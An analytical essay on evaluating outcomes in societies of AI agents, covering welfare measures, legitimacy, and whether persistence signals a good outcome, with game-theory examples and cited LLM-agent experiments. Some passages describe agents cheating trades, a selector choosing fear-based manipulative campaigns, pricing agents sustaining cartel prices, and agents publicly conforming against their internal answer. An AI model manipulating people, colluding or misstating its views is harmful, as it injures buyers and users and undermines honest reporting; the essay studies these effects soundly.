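Leaving some agents out can also be reasonable. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up a marketplace of 18 LLM agents, each of which could make one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two. In a trade, an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants. They compared eight sets of rules by the utility of the honest agents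 alone.

Mediation, in which two agents could hand a trade to a neutral program that carried out both sides, worked best. It scored 1,556 over 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 for communication alone and 685 for a rule that let agents pay to punish others. Central monitoring and fines produced a more equal market than mediation, with a Gini coefficient of 0.068 instead of 0.221, but scored only 1,288. Each figure comes from a single run. In a later test, a market with a supposedly more cunning kind of cheat scored 1,773, more than the market with simple cheats, so some of the smaller gaps may be chance.

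Leaving out the cheats makes sense because a stolen good benefits whoever consumes it. If the total included the thief's gain, theft would look like a harmless transfer, and the total would fall only if people traded less as a result. Ng and Shen knew which agents were cheats because they had written them. In a real market, somebody has to decide who is honest. A group of colluding sellers would call the one that lowers its price a defector, even though buyers need that seller most.

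### Choosing whom to count

The agents' own scores are the easiest results to collect, and developers often need nothing else to check whether the software works. But these scores need not reflect anyone's wellbeing, as in Ng and Shen's marketplace, where no one is actually hungry.

Counting principals is more meaningful than counting agents. A shopkeeper who pays for a pricing agent reasonably wants to know whether it raises the shop's profit. Those who count only principals can say that agents should serve their clients, as lawyers do, and that the law should protect everyone else. This works if the law does protect them. But it may not protect them from high prices that arise without an agreement because, as Tran and Yu point out, competition law targets agreements between people.

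Buyers can also be principals, if they have agents shopping for them. But a measure that counted only those buyers would leave out people who do their own shopping and pay the same high price. An agent's records may also miss its principal's losses. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe research in which platforms and sellers independently learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. An agent that paid too much because of such a bias might well record a successful purchase.

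The most defensible way to judge an outcome as a whole is to count the welfare of everyone who would fare differently under the outcomes being compared. None of them has a veto, so although the sellers' loss from a lower price counts, the buyers' larger gain outweighs it.

Counting more people can change the ranking again. Suppose each unit causes 25 worth of pollution damage to the neighbours. At a price of 20, the total is then 3,200 − 80 × 25 = 1,200, while at 60 it is 2,400 − 40 × 25 = 1,400. The cartel price now gives the higher total, although a price of 45, which covers the production cost and the damage, would be better still. An evaluator who counts only buyers and sellers is therefore assuming that the effects on everyone else are too small to change the ranking.

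Those effects are often hard to measure. Sales records don't include the 40 units that the sellers no longer make, or the people who would have bought them. Outside a simulation, researchers would also have to estimate how much people would buy at prices nobody is charging. This uncertainty is a good reason to report a range rather than leave buyers out, since leaving them out amounts to estimating their loss at zero.

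The welfare of AI systems themselves counts if they have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Nobody has settled whether any current system does. If some do, ignoring them would be the same kind of mistake as ignoring buyers, but their scores would still be weak evidence about their welfare. A pricing agent's profit, for example, belongs to the company that runs it. If every copy of an agent counted as much as a person, a company could also make its agents' welfare outweigh that of all its customers by running more copies. An evaluator who takes this possibility seriously therefore needs a view on what counts as one individual, as well as on whether the system has interests.

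### When lasting makes the harm worse

If the welfare of outsiders counts, a group's stability can be a reason for concern. In the worked example, buyers lose 7,200 if the sellers hold the price at 60 for three periods before their arrangement collapses, and 240,000 if it holds for 100 periods.

Similarly, a society of AI agents that descends into theft and disorder looks alarming, but it soon stops functioning, and much of the harm may stop with it. A society that coordinates well can pursue a harmful goal for much longer. It also remains useful to some people, who have reasons to defend it and to push for small changes in their favour. Its goals could drift a long way without any visible breakdown. Many of the most destructive human institutions were so destructive partly because they were well organised.

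The argument depends on the failure staying inside the group. If agents allocate hospital beds, a collapse hurts patients at once. Lee's experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether disorder protects outsiders. The four GPT-5 nano sellers never settled, and their buyers did badly. A market with two GPT-5 nano sellers and two DeepSeek sellers settled in only 2 of 20 runs, but its buyers got 91% of what they stood to gain from competition.

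## The case for judging by how an outcome was chosen and whether it can be changed

Suppose the landlord of the shared loading dock imposes the rotation that gives every firm 4. The total is as high as before, the shares are equal, and nobody outside the dock is worse off. The firms might still object that nobody asked them, that they can't challenge the schedule, and that no other dock will take them. Some people think such complaints count against an outcome however well it scores, so they ask whether those who live with it helped choose it, can contest it, and can leave.

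Philosophers have mostly discussed this in connection with governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, John Locke thought political authority needs the consent of the governed, Immanuel Kant asked only whether everyone could have consented to a law, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau required citizens to take an active part. The landlord's rotation probably passes Kant's test and fails Rousseau's. It passes Locke's only if the firms consent by continuing to use the dock, which is doubtful when they have nowhere else to go.

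### Cooperation as a way of choosing

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, apply this kind of thinking to AI. They call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers train and test it as though the rest of the world will not respond to it. After deployment, people, organisations and other AI systems do respond, and together they may end up in any of several equilibria. They use "cooperation" for the process by which a society selects good equilibria, avoids bad ones, and selects again as conditions change. Cooperation in this sense can include competition, and it does not require the society to ever reach an equilibrium.

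They also define a quantity called equilibrium selection risk. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a group's behaviour moves towards it. If deploying a system shifts a group from the basin of equilibrium E₁ to that of E₂, the risk is

W(E₁) − W(E₂),

where W is a measure of welfare. Despite its name, this is the size of a loss and not its probability. It can be positive even if the system does exactly what its designers intended.

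Suppose new pricing agents move the market in the previous section from a price of 20 to a price of 60. If W covers buyers and sellers, the equilibrium selection risk is 3,200 − 2,400 = 800. If W covers only the sellers, the risk is −1,600, so the shift counts as a gain. Trivedi and colleagues suggest defining W as either the sum or the minimum of the participants' results, and these can also disagree. A move from payoffs of 1, 1, 1 and 5 to 1.4 each is a loss of 2.4 by the sum but a gain of 0.4 by the minimum. So even an account that treats cooperation as a process needs a standard for outcomes to determine which equilibria are good.

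### Why participation might matter anyway

One practical reason is that an arrangement coordinates people only while they accept it, and those who consider it illegitimate resist it, work around it or withdraw. Open procedures also bring in information that a central planner lacks. For example, the fourth delivery firm may be the only one that knows its Tuesday load is medicine that spoils in the heat.

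Trivedi and colleagues go further and treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are admissible, not as a value to weigh against efficiency. They hold that a decision made without due process is illegitimate even when it is correct. This is hard to accept without exceptions. If an agent can prevent a blackout by cutting power to a few factories but has no time to consult them, most people would want it to act. A right to contest the decision afterwards and be compensated is easier to defend than a right to be consulted every time.

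Another argument starts from disagreement about values. The sum, the minimum and Sen's measure rank the same outcomes differently, and thoughtful people disagree about which ranking is right. A designer who builds one of these measures into an AI system settles that question for everyone affected. A vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result and a chance to reopen it later, even though it doesn't reveal the correct answer. But voting rules also favour some values over others, since majority rule and unanimity protect different people. The argument therefore works best where people who disagree about outcomes can agree on a procedure.

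### When a system changes what people want

The most troubling argument is that a system can shape the preferences by which people judge it. Suppose that recommendation agents persuade the buyers in the pricing example that every unit is worth 20 more, although the product is the same. At a price of P, they want 120 − P units instead of 100 − P. At the cartel price of 60, they buy 60 units instead of 40. Their measured surplus is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800, the sellers' profit is 2,400, and the total is 4,200. The competitive market produced only 3,200, so a cartel that changes its customers' tastes appears better than competition without persuasion. By the buyers' original tastes, however, their surplus is 600 and the total is 3,000.

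Choosing a different formula doesn't fix this, because the total, the minimum, the product and the Gini coefficient all take people's payoffs as given. A system that can change what produces a high payoff can improve any of these measures without improving anyone's situation. Counts of deaths or hungry people are less vulnerable to this, but deciding how much they matter relative to other things still depends on what people care about.

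How often this happens is less clear. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of YouTube, which found that users consistently moved from milder to more extreme content and could reach that content through recommendations. This is good evidence that users' tastes changed, but weaker evidence that recommendations caused the change.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a subtler case in which an AI assistant pursues a person's stated goal while gradually narrowing the person's ability to revise it. Instead of judging outcomes by satisfaction, the paper proposes a set of conditions: people should have meaningful options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, be able to change their aims, and have a say in governing the systems that shape their choices. These conditions also help distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. A music teacher changes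 a pupil's tastes too, but the pupil can see it happening and stop going to lessons.

A system could still make people lose interest in leaving or taking part. But an evaluator can check whether people can leave, and what they would lose by leaving, without asking how satisfied they are. This makes these conditions harder to manipulate than a satisfaction score.

### Cooperation produced by manipulation

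Cooperation rates have a similar weakness. De Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) tried to measure it in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*. They simulated a network of 80 agents, a few of which had many more connections than the rest. Every ten steps, a language model wrote a campaign to encourage cooperation, and the researchers added variants to make a pool of six. They designed many of the variants to break rules against fear-based themes, exaggerated or misleading claims, and excessive intensity.

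They compared three ways of choosing a campaign. The first had no limits and took whichever campaign promised the most cooperation. The second, a simple filter, removed the campaigns that broke the rules and took the most intense one left. The full system also filtered, but then weighed expected cooperation against the risk of manipulation, weakened each campaign's effect by 30% and made it fade faster. The overall score was

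cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness,

where integrity concerns the quality of the information agents receive, and fairness falls when campaigns bear more heavily on well-connected agents than on others.

| | No limits | Simple filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
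| Overall score | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

All ten times it chose without limits, the selector picked a fear-based campaign aimed at the best-connected agents. That campaign produced the most cooperation but the lowest overall score. De Curtò and de Zarzà call such results "manipulative equilibria", stable cooperation that is efficient but ethically unacceptable.

However, the trade-off between cooperation and autonomy is partly an assumption. The agents followed a formula instead of using language models. In that formula, an agent's chance of cooperating rises with its exposure to campaigns multiplied by its susceptibility. Autonomy was 1 minus 0.18 times the average of that same product, so exposure had to raise cooperation and lower autonomy, and the choice of 0.18 determined how much autonomy fell. Without autonomy in the overall score, the simple filter would score highest, at about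 0.76, ahead of the full system at 0.75 and no limits at 0.74. With autonomy included, the full system's small advantage over the simple filter was not statistically significant in five repetitions.

The experiment illustrates that a selector that maximises cooperation will choose manipulation if it is available and works. It does not show that language models prefer to manipulate, because the model's own campaigns consistently used moral themes and factual claims, and the fear-based ones came from the researchers. It also provides little evidence about participation, because the researchers wrote the "constitution" and the agents could neither vote on it nor leave the network.

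### Fair votes with bad results

Most defenders of procedures accept that a fair procedure can produce a bad outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a decision can be legitimate because of how people made it, even if it is not fully just, since legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice.

In Rehm's fishery, for example, when the lake could not feed all five agents, removing some of them early could have saved the others. The agents often drafted laws to do this, but passed only 3.4% of them. Their refusal to expel anyone may be admirable, but almost every group then suffered starvation.

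The votes also depended heavily on presentation. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put versions of it to eight models. When the preview named an agent that the law would remove at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would come later and the preview named nobody, 55% of votes were in favour, although most voters described the removal in their own words. In a separate test under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. So whoever writes the ballot can have more influence than any voter, even when every vote counts equally.

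This does not yet justify abolishing the vote. Rehm also let a single agent enact laws alone, and 15% of those groups lasted without starvation, compared with 2.5% under majority rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among groups that kept the vote but used extended reasoning, 27.5% did. Voting procedures can also adapt better. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) found that rules agents voted for did worse than rules evolved by automated search in a standard public goods game, but better once contributing destroyed value.

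There is some evidence that accountability improves outcomes among humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites Amartya Sen's claim that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians there have a reason to respond to the poor. But this is a reason to value participation for its results. Anyone who values participation for its own sake has to say how much worse an outcome they would accept to get it, and they should probably accept only a slightly worse one for a group facing starvation.

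### People are slow

A shop whose agent changes prices every hour will have changed them 720 times by the end of a 30-day public consultation. Trivedi and colleagues include this mismatch in speed in their own case, noting that AI systems can change policy in days while new laws and norms may take years.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the underlying trade-off in the 1960s. The more people who must agree to a decision, the less likely it is to harm someone who objects, but the longer the bargaining takes. They argued that people would choose a rule that minimises the combined burden of harm and bargaining, which is usually well short of unanimity. Delay does more harm when agents are fast, because a harmful pattern can repeat thousands of times during the bargaining.

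The best reply is that people can set limits instead of approving each action. For example, they can set a price ceiling, let the agents work within it, and change it when it causes trouble. They can also let those affected pause a system while they argue about it. That works well for a pricing agent, since the shop can go back to yesterday's prices, but less well for an agent that allocates hospital beds, where a pause can itself cause deaths.

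Oversight of this kind also requires people who can still tell when something is wrong. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who rely on AI diagnoses for so long that they no longer catch the errors the AI misses. They keep the formal authority to overrule the AI but lose the skill to do it well.

### When the voters are copies

If agents vote on behalf of people, speed is no longer a problem, but a majority vote may be weaker evidence that the decision is right. A classic argument for majority voting is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, votes for what they believe, and errs independently of the others, a larger group is more likely to reach the right decision. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of one model that always vote alike are right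 only 60% of the time, the same as a single copy. Real copies with different instructions and memories will fall somewhere in between.

The condition that voters say what they believe is also doubtful. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After the model answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Between 8% and 90% of agents then switched to the peers' answer, depending on the model.

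The researchers examined the internal states of the agents that switched, using a technique that estimates which words a model is disposed to produce. In three of the four models, the original country, here Spain, was among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated country was, by 22 to 85 percentage points. When the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer, the original country appeared more often in all four models. A stated consensus can therefore exaggerate how far agents agree. However, a model can represent a premise without believing it, and these were small open models answering factual questions rather than voting on rules.

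Near-unanimity is a reason to look more closely at how agents reached a decision. In a simulated town described in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, agents running one model cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which the company likened to rubber-stamping. But agents may also agree because the proposals are good, so submitting some deliberately bad ones would help show whether the agents judge proposals on their merits or approve them regardless.

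### Measuring the power to change an outcome

The share of votes against a proposal is a rough measure of dissent. A better one compares the votes agents cast privately before a discussion with those they cast publicly after it, and includes how much approval changes when someone rewords the ballot.

A right to leave is worth only as much as the best alternative. The delivery firm with the 3 a.m. slot can leave, but it would get 0 instead of 1, so the right gives it no bargaining power. An evaluator should therefore record what each party would get after leaving, including the cost of moving its data or finding new partners. The number of departures is a poor substitute for this record. In the pricing example, the buyers of 40 units left the market when the price rose to 60, and their leaving was part of the harm. The factory's neighbours suffer from its pollution but aren't in the market,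 so they can't leave it.

Evaluators can measure correction time by introducing a known error and recording how long the group takes to notice it, decide what to do and recover. Equilibrium selection risk omits this time, even though the same loss per period adds up to more the longer a group takes to reverse it.

Reversibility is harder to measure because it can look like instability. In the letter-naming experiment, a few planted agents were sometimes enough to overturn a convention. That makes a bad convention easy to replace, but it also lets a few saboteurs replace a good one. Most groups need an arrangement that recovers from accidents and sabotage but can be changed by a proper decision of those it affects. To test for this, an evaluator would have to try changing the same arrangement with a few planted agents and with a vote, and compare how often each succeeds.

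## Does lasting show that an outcome is good? Theory and economic history

The choice between these standards would matter much less if bad outcomes tended to disappear. Game theory gives several reasons to think that bad outcomes can easily last, and a few to think that lasting is sometimes evidence that an outcome is good. The argument for treating it as evidence is that people leave arrangements that serve them badly, and rivals copy whatever works better. If so, an evaluator who knows only that a pattern has lasted for years can infer something about how well people fare under it.

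### What patient players can sustain

In a single round of the four-player public goods game, the only equilibrium is for everyone to withhold. When the game repeats without a known last round, this is no longer the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains for the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, and that every player contributes until somebody withholds, after which all withhold for good. A player who always contributes gets 2 per round. One who withholds gets 2.5 once and then 1 per round. Contributing is at least as good if

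2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is true whenever δ is at least 1/3.

The same threat can support much worse patterns. Suppose player A always keeps its unit, the other three always contribute, and any departure leads everyone to withhold for good. A then gets 2.5 per round and the others get 1.5 each. If B also withholds, it gets 2 in that round and 1 in every later round, so B does better to keep contributing whenever δ is above 1/2. With δ at 0.9, the group could also settle into contributing only every tenth round, for an average of 1.1 each per round. Never contributing is an equilibrium for any δ.

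The general result is the folk theorem. Each player has a floor, which is the most it can secure when all the others try to minimize its payoff. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the group can produce and that leaves each player above its floor is the result of some equilibrium. In the public goods game, the floor is 1. At the loading dock, the fourth firm's floor is 0, because the other three can block it from every slot. A schedule that gives that firm 1 can therefore last, and so could one that gives it 0.1.

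So if patient players have kept up a pattern for a long time, an observer can conclude little more than that each player probably gets more than its floor. Outsiders, such as the customers of colluding sellers, don't have even that protection, because they make no moves in the game.

One objection is that players who can talk would not carry out a threat that hurts everyone. They would agree to start again after a lapse, and because everyone would expect this, the threat would not deter anyone. This objection rules out some equilibria, but it weakens the threats behind good patterns as much as those behind bad ones. A better objection is that the theorem covers which patterns can last, not how likely they are to arise or to survive a disturbance.

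### Punishment that stabilises anything

Punishment can also sustain a pattern that helps nobody. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) shows that if members punish those who break a rule, and also punish those who fail to punish, almost any rule can become stable once it is common.

Suppose 11 agents follow a rule that each must destroy one unit of its own income every round and fine any agent that breaks the rule. A fine costs the agent imposing it 0.1 and its target 0.5, and failing to impose one also breaks the rule. An agent that stops destroying income saves 1 but loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 in fines. An agent that destroys its income but refuses to fine a violator saves 0.1 and also loses 5. No agent gains by breaking the rule alone, so all 11 keep making themselves poorer. Enforcement costs them nothing while everyone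 obeys, because nobody has to impose a fine.

The duty to punish is essential. Without it, members who follow the rule but leave the punishing to others can exploit those who punish, whose efforts benefit the whole group (Henrich and Boyd 2001). The rule also has to be common already, because a single enforcer among ten violators would destroy one unit, spend another on fines, and change nothing if the violators did not respond.

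A rule that benefits its founders is therefore more likely to get started than a pointless one. But a useful rule can become harmful when circumstances change, while the punishments for breaking it stay the same.

### The stag hunt

A group can get stuck even if nobody punishes anyone. In the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau, each hunter meets a random partner. Two who hunt stag get 4 each, anyone who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, and a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets 0. If a share p of the others hunt stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, so it does at least as well as hunting hare only if p is at least 75%.

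In a stag hunt, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are both equilibria, and both recover from small disturbances. Everyone is better off when all hunt stag, but hare is "risk-dominant", meaning it is the better choice when the others are equally likely to hunt either. In that case, hare yields 3 on average and stag only 2.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied what happens in the long run if agents keep moving towards the choice that currently has the highest payoff but occasionally make random errors. In games like this one, with two players, two choices and two such equilibria, the group spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium as errors become rare. Economists call an outcome that persists in this way "stochastically stable". Peyton Young independently reached a similar conclusion in the same year.

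To see why, suppose that each of 11 hunters does in every round what would have been best against the other ten in the round before, but errs 1% of the time. A hunter will keep hunting stag only if at least eight of the other ten did so in the round before.

| Everyone starts with | Errors needed in one round to switch the group | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | about 6,400 rounds |
| Hare | 9 | about 18 quadrillion rounds |

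Rarer errors make both habits last longer, but they prolong hare far more, so the worse outcome lasts longer. Suppose an observer thinks that such a group is equally likely to have started with stag or hare. If the observer then learns only that the group's habit has not changed in 20,000 rounds, the chance that the habit is stag falls from 50% to about 4%.

The result depends on how much an agent loses when an attempt at the better outcome fails. Kandori and colleagues also show that when both choices have the same worst-case payoff, the group settles into the better equilibrium. If hare hunters also got 0 when their partner hunted stag, stag would be the better choice once 43% of the others hunted it, and errors would favour stag. A designer can achieve something similar with insurance, by guaranteeing lone stag hunters 2.5. Stag would then be the better choice once a third of the others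 hunted it, and the insurer would almost never have to pay, because nearly everyone would have a partner.

The prediction also depends on how often errors occur and whether they are independent. If hunters who are doing well experiment less, the prediction can reverse. If contented stag hunters made one error in 10,000 choices and hare hunters made one in ten, the group of 11 would spend most of its time hunting stag. Nobody has a general theory of how often AI agents make such errors, or of whether they make them independently. If copies of one model all misread the same message, three errors in a round could occur far more often than calculated.

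The long run can also be too long to matter. In a group of 101 hunters, the stag hunt ends only after 26 simultaneous errors, which take more than 10²⁷ rounds to occur on average. Such a group will keep whichever habit it started with, so its habit is not evidence about which equilibrium is better.

### Labels that turn into classes

Some stable outcomes are unfair without being wasteful. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that meet in random pairs to divide a pie. Each demands 30%, 50% or 70% of it. If their demands add up to more than 100%, both get nothing; otherwise, each gets what it demanded. An agent remembers its recent opponents' demands and makes the demand that would have won it the most pie against them, but with a small probability it chooses at random.

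Axtell and colleagues then gave each agent a label, dark or light, that had no bearing on its abilities. Agents could see a partner's label and remembered how each kind had behaved. After 225 periods of one run with 50 agents of each kind, most agents split the pie equally with their own kind, but when the two kinds met, dark agents demanded 70% and light agents accepted 30%. The difference arose by chance, and agents then learned from experience to expect it. A light agent that expects its partner to demand 70% does best to ask for 30%, and a dark agent that expects its partner to ask for 30% does best to demand 70%.

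The 70–30 split wastes nothing, so it has the same total as an equal split. In another run, the light agents also developed no custom among themselves, and often demanded too much or too little of one another. Axtell and colleagues describe the result as a divided underclass under a united elite, although every agent was making its best reply to what it had experienced.

In the very long run, errors favour the equal split. Suppose an agent remembers its last 20 encounters with the other kind. A dark agent used to getting 70% will switch to demanding half once six of those partners have demanded half. Under an equal split, it takes at least nine partners making unusual demands to make an agent change its own. Inequality is therefore easier to upset, and if memory is long enough, the population large enough and errors rare enough, a society will spend most of its time at or near equality.

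But the wait grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their memory. Without labels, a population can fall into a quarrelsome state in which the average agent gets only about a quarter of the pie, and one such state lasted for more than a billion periods. Even ten agents who remembered 18 encounters took about a million periods on average to leave it. Axtell and colleagues didn't measure how long the class system lasts, because escapes were too rare to study even in small populations chosen to make escape easy.

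They point out that no human society gives its members a million interactions each in which to reach equality, but software agents might have that many. At one deal per second, a million deals take less than 12 days, though a billion take over 30 years. Faster interaction would shorten some of these waits to a practical length and leave others far too long. For AI agents, the label could be as trivial as the name of the company that supplied a negotiating partner.

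### Why extortion tends to lose

The best theoretical evidence that bad patterns die out comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player enforce a relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other does. For example, an extortionate player can ensure that its gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its opponent's.

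The victim's best reply is to cooperate every time. It then averages about 1.91 points per round, and the extortioner about 3.73. Defecting in retaliation would earn the victim less. So between two players, extortion looks like an exploitative outcome that can last indefinitely.

In a population, extortioners also meet each other. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, point out that two extortioners end up defecting against each other and get only 1 each. A newcomer that always cooperates would get 1.91 against each extortioner, so it would outscore them and spread.

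This keeps extortioners from taking over, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate them. If the only other strategy is to cooperate unconditionally, the replicator equation leads to five cooperators for every four extortioners, and everyone averages about 2.5 instead of 3. To drive out exploiters, a population needs members that do well with each other and are harder to exploit.

Adami and Hintze found such a case with a related coercive strategy, which holds every opponent to an average payoff of 2. They matched it against "Pavlov", which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The coercive strategy won every direct contest, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov players got 3 each, while two coercive players got only 2 each. Pavlov therefore earned more on average in any mixture and drove the coercive strategy to extinction, in the equations and in simulations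 with 1,024 agents.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied "generous" strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. A generous player either shares the full benefits of cooperation with its partner or ends up with less than the partner. In all but the smallest populations, selection favoured replacing extortionate strategies with generous ones, and when selection was weak, some generous strategies could resist every possible challenger. In simulations that allowed any strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near these robust strategies as they would have by chance.

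In these models, everyone belongs to one population and successful strategies spread. Persistence is good evidence of welfare in this setting, because the strategies that last are ones that get the most out of cooperation. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, like a host species and the microbes living inside it. An extortioner then never plays against its own kind. Many markets also have separate populations, such as selling agents and buying agents, or platforms and the businesses that depend on them.

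Exploiters can also escape the problem by recognising one another. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive strategy a tag, so that it cooperated with its own kind and coerced everyone else. With the tag, it beat players that always defect whenever it started with more than 20% of the population. They expect such an advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to counteract it, such as imitating the tag. Imitation may be harder when the exploiters are copies of a proprietary model and can identify one another in ways outsiders can't observe.

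Generalising from a contest among a few strategies is also risky. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well across diverse settings.

### Competition between groups

A group whose members destroy their own income may be stable until it has to compete with a group that doesn't do this. Suppose one group punishes members who fail to destroy a unit of their income, while another punishes those who fail to contribute to a public good. Neither rule will change from within. But the second group is richer, so it may outlast the first, absorb its members or have its rules copied. Punishment helps this process because it preserves the differences between groups that competition acts on.

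Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, describe a case in which people punish those who break useful norms, even though this leaves the punishers worse off than others in their group. If groups die out often enough, this habit can spread, because groups that have it are more likely to survive. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that cooperation backed by punishment can evolve without competition between groups. If they are right, cooperation is easier to explain, but there is less reason to assume that such competition has eliminated the harmful rules that punishment can support.

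Competition between groups favours whatever helps a group outlast its rivals. Its members' welfare can help, but a group might also win by working its members harder or by robbing its neighbours. A cartel earns more than sellers that compete, and may well outlast them for that reason. Survival is better evidence of a good outcome when members can choose their group, because the group then has to offer them something to keep them. It still has no reason to avoid harming outsiders.

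### Elites and inefficient institutions

Bowles asks why slavery, feudalism and other highly unequal systems lasted so long, some for millennia. In an influential answer, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that those who could change a wasteful institution often stand to lose from changing it.

An elite may block a reform even when the reform would increase total production enough to benefit everyone. Suppose an elite takes 40 of the 100 units an economy produces each year, and sharing political power would raise production to 150. The other citizens could promise the elite 60 and still have 90 instead of their current 60. But after the reform, the elite would no longer have the power to enforce that promise. If it expects to end up with 20, it will block the reform, and the economy will produce 50 fewer units a year than it could. The elite also can't get the extra production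 by keeping its power and promising to let people keep the gains from their investments, because nobody could hold it to that promise either.

In a 2006 paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that whether elites block change depends on how secure they are and how much competition they face. A very secure elite has little to fear from change, and one that faces strong competition can't risk falling behind. Elites are most likely to block change when they face little competition but could lose their position if change happens. An institution's survival in those circumstances is evidence of who holds power, but it is little evidence of how everyone else is doing.

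The mita, a forced labour draft in colonial Peru and Bolivia, is probably the best-studied example. From 1573 until 1812, Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) compared modern districts on either side of the draft's boundary, along a stretch where altitude and ethnic make-up were similar. In districts once subject to the draft, household consumption in 2001 was about 25% lower, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

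Dell attributes this largely to land ownership and public services. The colonial government restricted large estates inside the draft area to keep workers available for the mines. Landowners outside that area later used their connections to obtain roads, which small farmers still use. Dell presents the estates only as some protection against an even more exploitative state, not as good for the poor in general.

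Researchers now dispute how long the damage lasted. Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, collected data on 500 indigenous settlements across Peru. Communities subject to forced labour lost population relative to others during the first century but then recovered, and they found no lasting effect on literacy, land ownership, roads or night-time light. Abad and Maurer argue that colonial provinces had no fixed borders, so Dell's map puts some communities on the wrong side of the boundary. Dell disagrees with their interpretation.

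Neighbouring districts also resemble each other for many reasons, so a thousand households in a few dozen districts provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) re-analysed one leading result from each of 30 studies of this kind using methods that account for this resemblance, and only two remained statistically significant at the 5% level. The p-value for Dell's consumption result was 0.19, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 19% of the time if the draft had no effect. Dell had already reported that the consumption estimate was imprecise in the most flexible version of the analysis, while the results for stunting were firmer. Conley and Kelly stress that their test doesn't show the effect is absent.

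The 25% figure is therefore plausible but far from settled. The dispute matters less for whether lasting shows that an institution is good, because both sides agree that forced labour harmed the communities subject to it, and the draft remained law for nearly 240 years.

Abad and Maurer's account of the draft's decline is more useful here than the argument about its legacy. Men escaped the draft by moving to communities where they counted as migrants and were exempt. Other employers offered wages, some communities paid silver instead of sending workers, and others refused to send anyone. The number of men who reported for work fell steeply, and by 1812 the draft had almost stopped operating. So the law lasted much longer than the practice, which faded as people found ways to avoid it.

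### When persistence is informative

How much an evaluator can learn from persistence depends on how much more likely a good pattern is to last than a bad one. In symbols,

odds that the pattern is good, given that it lasted = earlier odds × P(lasts if good) ÷ P(lasts if bad).

Suppose good and bad patterns are equally common at first. If 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones last a year, a pattern that has lasted a year has a 75% chance of being good. If agents punish every departure from a pattern, so that 90% of the bad ones last too, the chance is 50%, the same as at the start.

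The ratio is high when the people harmed by a pattern can easily leave it for something better. If a town has ten loading docks and a firm has used the same one for years, its slots there are probably acceptable. If the town has only one dock, we learn very little from the firm's continued use of it. Each party must also be able to do better by leaving alone. Any hare hunter is free to try hunting stag, but one who does so alone gets 0.

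Lasting is also better evidence that an outcome is good if somebody has tried the alternatives. A price that has lasted because no seller has tried a lower one has not survived any competition. An evaluator can often check the logs to see whether any agents departed from the pattern and what happened to them. If they did worse, that counts in the pattern's favour when the alternative itself was worse, but not when they did worse only because others punished them or nobody joined them.

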